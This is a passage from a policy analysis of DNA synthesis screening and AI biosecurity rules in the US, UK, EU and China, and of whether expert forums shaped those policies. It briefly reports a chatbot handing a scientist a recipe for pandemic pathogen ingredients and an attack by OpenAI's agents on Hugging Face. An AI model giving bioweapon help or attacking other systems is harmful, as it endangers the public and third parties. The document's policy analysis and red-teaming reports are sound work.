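Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for machines already in use but does not require them to. Gronvall also warned that DNA synthesis is only one of several ways to alter an organism, and she wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

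Esvelt criticised the 50-nucleotide threshold as well, and found some of the policy's key wording vague. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who run programmes at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, share the concern about short strands. They call the policy a big step but report that advances in AI agents may have left many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. Although they have campaigned for screening for years, they are prepared to give it a lower priority if technology makes it less reliable.

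NIST must write standards, verify screeners and test suppliers within a year, but these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubted that the funds would arrive in time. Esvelt expected a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers. If NIST verifies too few screeners by October 2027, the government will have to postpone the rule or leave scientists with few places to buy DNA.

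A later president could also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's order less than 15 months after it appeared. NTI therefore wants Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one law that covers every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

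### Who tests AI models for biological risk?

Federal testing of AI models depends on the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, conducts much of this testing. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements allowing it to examine major new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published their joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biological capabilities, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

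These agreements do not allow CAISI to demand a model, delay its release or fine the developer. Biden's order came closest to compulsion by requiring companies to report their own red-teaming results. Trump's June 2026 order asked AI companies for voluntary access to their models, according to The Straits Times.

Voluntary testing has worked best with developers that already take biological risk seriously. In return, they can get useful help, such as advice from officials with access to classified information about weapons. A company that expects a bad result can decline to be tested. CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but only after its release.

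California has a binding law on AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. Each company still chooses its own tests and decides what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

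### Forum recommendations and US measures

The table compares the forums' main requests with US measures as of November 2026. A match does not show that a forum caused the measure.

| Forum recommendation | US measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers (NTI and Helena, 2023) | NSTM-6, for purchases with federal life-science funding; bills for all suppliers still pending | Partly adopted |
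| Prepare for benchtop synthesisers (Helena, 2023) | NSTM-6 requires new machines to refuse unauthorised jobs; older machines exempt | Partly adopted |
| Improve screening software (NTI, 2023) | NIST to set standards and test screeners, if it has the money | Partly adopted |
| Make biosecurity a condition of research grants (Munich participants, 2025) | NSTM-6, for DNA, RNA and synthesis machines | Partly adopted |
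| Share records of suspicious behaviour between companies (RAND, 2026) | NSTM-6 requires reports to federal authorities; the AI Action Plan proposed sharing between suppliers | Partly adopted |
| Check customers of other suppliers, such as contract laboratories (NTI, 2023) | None in NSTM-6 | Not adopted |
| Test AI models before release (NTI, 2023) | CAISI's agreements with developers; the June 2026 order | Voluntary only |
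| Set up a national AI institute that covers biological risk (NTI, 2025) | CAISI, founded before NTI made the recommendation | Adopted |
| Manage access to high-risk BDTs (NTI, 2026) | No federal requirement | Not adopted |

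## What have the United Kingdom, the European Union and others adopted?

Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union requires all DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. The UK has published guidance and is deciding whether to make it law, and the EU is considering a regulation. The EU has gone further than the US federal government on AI models, because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks.

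### Britain's screening guidance

British policy on this subject began with the *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023, four months before NTI proposed its forum. The government wanted the country to be resilient to biological threats by 2030 and to lead the world in responsible innovation. It also promised a proportionate approach to preventing the misuse of engineering biology.

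The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) followed this up on 8 October 2024 with guidance for everyone in Britain who makes, sells, orders or uses synthetic DNA or RNA. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) has separate requests for each group:

- Manufacturers should check who their customers are, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, and keep records for at least three years.
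- Resellers should know and record who buys from them.
- Makers of benchtop synthesisers should build screening into their machines, sell those that can make sequences of concern only to verified users, and keep track when a machine changes hands.
- Customers should be open about their identity and purpose.

If the virologist at the public health institute worked in Britain, a supplier following the guidance would ask for her name, her address, the purpose of her order and at least one further piece of evidence, such as her publications or the name of her institute's biosafety officer. It would also ask her to update her details at least every 18 months. If the order looked suspicious and she could not resolve the supplier's doubts, the supplier should refuse to make the gene and contact the Metropolitan Police.

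A British supplier can skip these checks without breaking the law. DSIT asks companies that follow the guidance to say so on their websites, but the guidance does not provide for anyone to test their software. The guidance also defines sequences of concern by their similarity to organisms and toxins that the government regulates, so a company that followed this definition exactly could miss an AI-designed protein unlike any of them. DSIT allows suppliers to use a better method if they have one.

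Some older British laws do bind suppliers and their customers. Anyone who wants to keep or use certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including some of their DNA, must first notify the Home Office, and can go to prison for up to five years for breaking the rules. Some animal pathogens require a licence from the Health and Safety Executive, and exporters need a licence for controlled items. These laws regulate known dangerous material. They do not require a company to check whether an order contains any, but a company that never checked could break them without realising.

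### Will Britain make screening compulsory?

In its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from 14 July, the UK government planned to decide by July 2027 whether to put the screening guidance on a statutory footing. It also planned to look at options for a law to reduce the risks from AI-enabled biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows", but set no date for this.

DSIT and RAND Europe surveyed DNA providers about screening. The progress report mentions a survey on uptake but does not give the share of companies that follow the guidance. That figure would help ministers decide whether to legislate, because a law would change little if almost every British supplier already screened. Ministers also have a cost-benefit study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, published in December 2025. DSIT invited the centre to present it, according to a minister's reply in Parallel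 Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister and disbanded DSIT, so other people will now have to make the decision. In August, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene when AI companies form close partnerships with academic institutions that hold large genome datasets.

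A government spokesperson did not confirm a bill, and none appears to have followed by mid-November 2026. The July timetable is therefore the best public guide to when Britain might decide.

A British law would not bind foreign suppliers, but British and EU officials have discussed screening in a technical exchange on engineering biology. If Britain and the EU adopted similar rules, a buyer refused by a supplier in London would be less likely to succeed with one in Paris or Berlin.

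### The AI Security Institute

Britain's main measure on AI models is also voluntary. In 2023 the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including in biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's government funding at £360 million, compared with about $10 million this year for its US counterpart, CAISI. The British figure probably covers several years, but the difference would still be large.

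This funding helps the institute attract specialists and respond quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

In December 2025 the institute published its Frontier Trends Report, which covers AI models' abilities in several fields, including biology. The government plans a second edition and wants to use it when making policy on AI and biological risk. The institute's work is close to the outside testing that NTI's working group requested in October 2024. However, the institute depends on developers for early access and has no legal power to stop a release.

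### What will the AI Biosecurity Lab do?

The UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's announcement, reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses advanced AI to help Britain understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It will start by working to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

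The lab's first tasks are closest to the last of NTI's six recommendations from 2023, which is on pandemic preparedness. Neither involves restricting AI models, and the Cabinet Office gave the lab no power over AI developers or DNA manufacturers.

The lab is part of a £165 million public initiative. Of this, £65 million is for biological surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

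| Contributor | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding for the lab |
| UK government | £65 million | Separate funding for surveillance and countermeasures |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |
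| Google DeepMind | No amount announced | Research collaboration |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI company | No amount announced | Biological AI models and expertise |

Britain already has some systems the lab could build on. Eighteen National Health Service (NHS) sites have been setting up a service that sequences the genetic material in samples from patients with severe respiratory illness. The service takes an average of seven hours to reach a diagnosis, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Doctors do not have to guess which pathogen to test for, which would be especially useful for a new virus. The UK Health Security Agency, one of the initiative's members, also uses AI tools to predict which strains of bird flu could infect people.

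The government's July report credits a University of Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, intended to protect against whole families of viruses. A vaccine designed in days can still take much longer to test and approve. The lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator on preparing for health emergencies and regulating AI-designed medicines.

Two-thirds of the lab's £300 million comes from companies whose own models may add to the risk. This should cause few problems while the lab works on vaccines, because the companies have no reason to want that work to fail. The funding would be more awkward if the government later asked the lab to assess whether those companies' models were safe. The AI Security Institute currently does those assessments, and the October package gave it another £120 million.

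In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid sees a wider strategy of creating institutions outside government departments to research and monitor AI. Britain can set up such a body faster than it can pass a law, but if a company takes no interest in the body's work, the body can only advise or persuade it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Since August 2025, they have had to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines.

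The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers who sign it must examine four specified risks. One is that a model could enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, by making it easier to carry out or more harmful. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, evaluate the model, and add safeguards or hold it back if the risk is too high. The code is voluntary, but developers who do not sign it must comply with the Act another way.

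Most biological design tools fall outside these duties. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a tool that only designs proteins is unlikely to qualify. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Biden's order had a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the Act has no equivalent.

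### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission proposed rules for DNA suppliers in December 2025, as part of the Biotech Act. The Commission argues that some countries have no rules on screening products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens, and that the rules in other countries differ. It says this raises companies' costs, makes competition unfair and weakens prevention.

The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require suppliers to screen orders and verify who their customers are and why they need "biotechnology products of concern", according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the rules include reporting duties and cover benchtop synthesisers. A new Advisory Group on Biosecurity would monitor emerging risks, including AI models used in biology. Its monitoring could lead to rules for BDT developers but would not itself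 oblige them to do anything.

NTI has pointed out that the new American policy does not cover private buyers, such as the chemist with the factory tank. If she bought her gene in the EU, the Biotech Act would require the supplier to screen the order.

For the Biotech Act, the Commission proposed a regulation, which contains the rules on screening DNA orders, and a separate directive, which deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. In June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the directive, but this did not settle the screening rules (The National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026)).

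The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* reports that the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position on the directive before negotiations could start. Both the Parliament and the Council must also approve the regulation, and there is no sign that they had done so by November 2026.

### Would compulsory screening be worth the cost?

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies over ten years. Each resembles one that a government has chosen or proposed, but all the estimates are for the EU.

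| Policy | Closest example | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Britain's 2024 guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of research funding | US policy of November 2026 | €1.1 billion |
| Legal duty for all suppliers | Proposed Biotech Act | €4.6 billion |

The benefits come from avoiding accidents and deliberate attacks. They rise steeply when almost every supplier screens, because a careless or opportunistic customer can no longer easily find one that doesn't screen. A determined attacker could still try suppliers outside the EU but would probably need more attempts. The model includes this possibility.

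RAND Europe also estimates that every euro spent on compulsory screening would avoid €6 in losses. If the net benefit is €4.6 billion a year, the annual cost must be about:

€4.6 billion ÷ (6 − 1) = €0.92 billion

This is roughly the value of the entire world market for DNA synthesis in 2023, which was 7.16 billion yuan according to Zhang's figures. Checking European orders could hardly cost that much, so most of the total probably comes from research that scientists delay, change, abandon or move abroad because of the rules. RAND Europe counts these effects as a cost.

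RAND Europe assumes each flagged order costs €100 to resolve and thinks better tools could reduce this. Some companies report paying only $20 to check a customer. If the rules set clear standards and allowed quick reviews, fewer scientists would give up on a project or look for a supplier elsewhere.

The estimated benefits are much less certain than they look, because they depend on how often very rare disasters happen and how many of them screening would prevent. The ranking of the three policies is more credible than the estimates themselves, because it follows largely from how many suppliers each policy covers. Sentinel Bio, whose staff have campaigned for screening, helped fund the study, so a second estimate from a group with no position on the subject would be useful.

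RAND Europe does not expect much research to leave the EU. Synthetic DNA is a small part of most research budgets, and the big international suppliers already face similar expectations elsewhere. If other countries also adopted screening, the net benefit to the EU would rise by about half.

### China and New Zealand

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers of equipment and biological materials on an official control list to register their purchases so that the authorities can trace them. Individuals may not buy listed items. This legal duty applies to buyers and to listed items, which is different from requiring manufacturers to screen every DNA order. In February 2026 NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for mandatory screening, which suggests they did not consider existing rules in China or the United States sufficient.

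China's official AI Safety Governance Framework includes the risk that models could help people make biological weapons. The framework is guidance and has no penalties for developers of biological design tools who ignore it.

Mehta and Hopkins compare American screening policy with initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. The British and EU initiatives do not yet require suppliers to screen, so New Zealand's inclusion in the comparison does not mean that its suppliers are required to.

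### Who has a legal duty today?

In Britain, the United States and at least part of the EU, the chemist could still legally buy her gene from a company that checks neither the sequence nor her identity. The table shows the position in November 2026 and leaves out general laws, such as the ban on biological weapons.

| Jurisdiction | DNA supplier | BDT developer | Developer of a leading LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
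| United Kingdom | No duty to screen; older laws cover listed pathogens, toxins and exports | No specific duty | No duty to test for biological risk |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty to screen; the Biotech Act would create one | Usually none under the AI Act | Must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| United States | No general duty; must screen to sell to federal grant holders once the new policy takes effect | No specific federal duty | No federal duty; California requires a published risk plan |

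## How much government policy can be traced to the forums?

Many government policies resemble something a forum had recommended. Resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because officials and convenors read the same research and consult the same experts. A claim of influence is more convincing if it passes four tests:

1. Timing: the forum made its recommendation before officials settled the policy.
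2. Design: the policy shares the recommendation's particular wording or design, as well as its general aim.
3. Testimony: a document or someone involved confirms the link.
4. Rivals: other explanations fit the facts less well.

The design test matters because many people wanted governments to require DNA screening, so the fact that a forum and a policy share this general aim is weak evidence that the forum influenced the policy. The rivals test is the hardest to pass, but a forum that fails it may still have contributed, since a policy can have several causes.

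| Policy | Timing | Design | Testimony | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI, October 2023 | NTI's report fails; Helena's consultations pass | Partial match with Helena | Helena's own claim | Developers' tests and older policy fit at least as well |
| US screening framework, April 2024 | Passes | General aim only | Officials credit the 2023 order | Older federal guidance fits better |
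| UK screening guidance, October 2024 | Doubtful, since the government set its aims in June 2023 | Closer to US government documents | No claim from Helena | Older policy fits better |
| US screening policy, November 2026 | Passes | Close match with EBRC's advice | General thanks from a funder | Events in 2026 explain the timing better |

### The October 2023 order on AI

NTI published its report on the day President Biden issued the order, so the published report cannot have caused it. An official from the White House science office took part in the project and could have passed its ideas to the administration earlier, but could equally have brought the administration's ideas to NTI.

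Helena is a better candidate because it began consulting experts nine months before the order, and government officials attended its retreat in Bellagio. Helena says its statement and related discussions influenced Senate testimony, reports on the UK's AI summit, and the US orders. It also says that senior people at the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security were among those who asked for briefings, but does not say when.

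Biden's order only partly matches what Helena recommended. Both included DNA screening and tests of AI models. But Helena wanted screening to be mandatory, and wanted policies on benchtop machines to cover more than publicly funded laboratories. The order used conditions on federal grants, which apply only to publicly funded research.

### Test tubes at the White House complex

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes another warning to officials, a briefing by Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector. He brought a small sealed container to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly. Casagrande said an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. An online essay, *How to solve AI biosecurity*, dates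 his visit to spring 2023, about six months before the order.

Accounts differ on who questioned the chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) also reports that the chatbot gave Casagrande the recipe. But according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Kevin Esvelt questioned ChatGPT and packed the box, and a colleague took it to the meeting. Esvelt may have prepared the demonstration and Casagrande presented it, which would explain the difference.

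The box showed that a chatbot would give dangerous advice and that a specialist could obtain the ingredients, but not that a novice could assemble them. Hersman and Nelson write that the box sent security officials a powerful message, but do not claim that it shaped the order. Nelson later signed NTI's 2025 statement, so even this account comes partly from someone involved in the forums.

If the briefing influenced the order, the forums would deserve little credit, because Casagrande, then managing director of the research firm Gryphon Scientific, was briefing officials directly. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic hired the firm to spend more than 150 hours red-teaming Claude. Casagrande told Semafor that the models were far more capable in science than he had expected.

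Anthropic was also talking to the government directly. In the summer of 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He said Anthropic had briefed officials on this assessment and that all of them "found the results disquieting", according to Fox News. This, too, is a participant's account of his own influence, but it fits well with the order's requirement that AI developers share the results of similar tests.

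*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, identifies references to biological weapons in the executive order's sections on assessing AI models, companies' reports and security reviews of federal data. Provisions this varied probably had several sources. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden, has since said that the administration was "very alert" to AI's effects on biology, according to AlterNet.

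### The April 2024 screening framework

In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House science office (OSTP) said it was acting "as directed by" Biden's order. The order had given OSTP 180 days, so a framework was due that April regardless of what NTI's forum did. The forum's first session ended less than three weeks before publication, which left almost no time for its discussions to affect the text.

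NTI and Helena both called for a duty to screen in 2023, so their recommendations pass the timing test. However, the government's approach to screening was much older. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed standards for DNA companies in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), 14 years before the forums on AI began. It published a broader version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), 17 days before Biden's order. That version set baseline standards for manufacturers and described good practice for everyone else involved. The main change in 2024 was to make screening a condition of research funding, which Biden's order had already required.

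Companies had also influenced the government's approach. Epstein and colleagues trace screening software to private groups in the mid-2000s, before the first federal guidance. Gammack says the industry's common protocol is now based on that guidance. Officials and DNA companies had therefore been borrowing ideas from each other for years.

After the framework was released, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an online guide for suppliers and scientists, with a sample compliance form and lists of screening tools and of suppliers that had declared their compliance. The guide probably affected how well the policy worked, but it is not evidence that the centre helped to write the policy.

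### Britain's October 2024 guidance

The British government promised in its June 2023 strategy, four months before NTI's report, to address the misuse of engineering biology. Helena was holding its consultations around then but does not list the British guidance among the documents it influenced.

The guidance looks more like American policy than the work of any forum. It addresses much the same groups as the guidance HHS published a year earlier, and its 50-nucleotide threshold matches the one the US framework had already set for October 2026. British officials may have copied these features, or experts may have given both governments the same advice.

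The pandemic may also have prompted some government policy. During the pandemic, a biosecurity working group of the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries with international and nongovernmental organisations, called on countries to write standard screening guidance. The group wanted to speed up research on vaccines and treatments while preventing misuse, which gave governments a reason to act unrelated to AI.

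The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's contact with officials over its cost-benefit study came too late to influence the guidance, which appeared more than a year before the study. The study could still influence a future law.

### The November 2026 screening policy

This case is the closest match between outside advice and a government's design. In June 2025 EBRC advised the White House to require, through grant terms, that scientists buy DNA only from suppliers whose screening had passed an outside assessment. The new policy replaced suppliers' self-attestation with much the same requirement as EBRC had proposed.

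This idea could have come from sources other than EBRC. OSTP had described "verifiable" screening as an aim in 2024, and EBRC was responding to an order that President Trump had already signed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sent OSTP its own advice in July 2025 (*Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*), and NTI made a submission on the AI Action Plan. When several groups recommend similar measures, the final text cannot show which of them persuaded officials. EBRC was also giving technical advice on DNA screening, so even a proven link would be weak evidence that meetings on AI influenced policy.

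The day after the policy appeared, Monrad and colleagues called it a major milestone for Sentinel Bio's effort. They thanked "the champions inside and outside of government who made it happen" but did not name them. In its own analysis, NTI credits the executive branch with designing the system.

The policy's timing is especially hard to attribute to the forums. Their recommendations had been public since 2023, and the White House was well past its own deadline. Drafting may have taken that long, but several new pressures also arose in 2026.

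ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that biosecurity had largely dropped off the administration's agenda until incidents that year made the dangers of advanced AI seem less theoretical. One was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did not involve biology, but it may have made officials more willing to believe other warnings about AI.

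AI companies were also lobbying. The heads of four AI developers had signed the June open letter. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Later that month, in a letter published by his office, Senator Ossoff asked the White House science office whether it was considering tighter rules and what new powers it needed.

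These lobbyists did not get what they had asked for, since the policy is not a law and does not cover private buyers. They may have persuaded the White House to finish a policy that was already due. Mehta and Hopkins similarly attribute the political momentum behind screening to several causes, including security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

The pandemic probably influenced this policy as well. Trump's 2025 order, which led to it, was mainly about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The dispute over whether covid escaped from a laboratory had made these experiments a political issue. In July 2026 the administration issued a related policy on high-risk research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health,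 defended it as a way to stop the most dangerous work and hold scientists, institutions and funders accountable. The screening policy's penalties for a whole institution fit this concern with accountability more clearly than they fit worries about AI.

### What does a citation prove?

The clearest trace of an NTI recommendation in an intergovernmental setting is a 2024 statement by the working group that had called for screening guidance during the pandemic. The Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* cites NTI's 2023 report, copies its list of six recommendations and supports them all, starting with the international AI-Bio Forum. It therefore passes the tests of timing, design and testimony.

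This shows that NTI's ideas reached people who work with governments, but not that any government adopted them. The statement has no deadlines, budget or tasks for particular countries. The working group includes nongovernmental organisations as well as countries, so nonprofits may have helped write the endorsement.

In the same statement, the group praises the 2023 HHS guidance and Biden's order, and encourages DNA companies abroad to comply with American rules so that they can sell to US-funded scientists. Here outside experts were promoting a government's policy, whereas convenors usually claim to have shaped one. If a foreign law later resembles a forum's recommendation, both may therefore derive from US policy.

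### People who change jobs

People can carry ideas between sectors without anyone citing the source. Tessa Alexanian spent several years at IBBIS building its free screening software and encouraging companies around the world to use it. Monrad and colleagues describe her as a key adviser on many major policy efforts. She now runs Sentinel Bio's programme on DNA security.

Alexanian joined Sentinel Bio as the November 2026 policy came out, so her work there cannot have influenced it. Her earlier advice might have, but Monrad and colleagues do not say which policies she advised on or what she recommended. They were explaining why they had hired her, so they had a reason to stress her influence.

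Other people have crossed between sectors in different directions:

- Ben Buchanan went from advising President Biden to advising Anthropic.
- Nicole Wheeler helped to write NTI's 2023 report, and by 2025 she was working at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.
- David Relman, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, worked on pandemic response in Biden's White House.

Buchanan's move came after the 2023 order, so it does not show that Anthropic influenced the order. The move may give him an interest in how people remember the administration's work on AI. Wheeler took her knowledge of the forums into a public body that funds research but does not write screening rules.

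These careers make influence plausible but harder to trace. An official who once attended a forum may recommend screening because of what she heard there, or the convenor may have invited her because she already supported it. Someone who has worked on the subject for ten years may not remember where she first heard an idea.

### Recommendations that governments did not adopt

A fair test also has to count the recommendations that governments did not follow. If a forum makes 20 recommendations and governments later adopt policies similar to three of them, listing only those three will make the forum look more influential than it was.

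| Recommendation | What happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend rules on benchtop machines beyond publicly funded users (Helena, 2023) | US policy covers only recipients of federal funding |
| Have contract laboratories check their customers (NTI, 2023) | Not in the new US policy |
| Spend much more on pandemic preparedness (NTI, 2023) | Britain announced new money; the US administration cut biosecurity staff |
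| Create an official international forum (Munich participants, 2025) | NTI's unofficial series is still the nearest equivalent |
| Require outside tests of DNA suppliers by January 2026 (EBRC, 2025) | Adopted for federal purchases, with full effect in October 2027 |
| Manage access to high-risk BDTs (NTI, 2026) | No requirement in the United States, Britain or the EU |

Sentinel Bio's plans confirm that some of these gaps remain. Monrad and colleagues say that a new programme will start with contract research organisations, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

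Some successes did not last. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, AI developers no longer had to report tests for biological risk to the federal government.

Governments have mostly adopted measures that were familiar before the forums began. DNA screening was almost 20 years old, and leading AI developers were already testing their models. Ideas more closely associated with the forums, such as managed access to BDTs and an official international body, have made much less progress in law. If the forums were a strong independent influence, we would expect more of their distinctive ideas to have become policy. However, NTI published its detailed framework for managed access only in January 2026, and new rules often take years.

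The forums may also have helped spread the older idea of DNA screening. Carter and colleagues connected it with AI in 2023, when politicians were becoming much more interested in AI than in DNA manufacturers. The four tests would probably miss this influence, because it changes how much attention a proposal gets without changing its content.

### Who has checked the convenors' claims?

Helena's claim about US executive orders is the most specific any convenor has made, but the evidence for it comes from Helena. The Chatham House rule makes the claim harder to confirm, because nobody can publicly identify an official who took an idea from Bellagio to the White House.

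Much of the published history comes from people close to the forums. Hopkins works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose staff have contributed to NTI's series. RAND, which has worked with both Helena and NTI, hosts a summary of the history by Epstein and colleagues. These writers have the expertise to write about screening policy, and neither history is intended to measure what the forums achieved.

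*Science*'s report on the November 2026 policy was more independent. According to 王's summary, Drew Endy, Kevin Esvelt and Gigi Gronvall assess the policy's strengths and weaknesses, but none of them credits a forum with the policy. Esvelt, however, had been involved in NTI's work.

To check the forums' influence properly, a researcher would start by asking the officials who drafted each policy which advice changed the text and which they rejected, then compare their answers with dated drafts, submissions and meeting records. Without naming anyone who spoke in confidence, Helena could publish the dates of its briefings and the passages in the executive orders that it believes it influenced.
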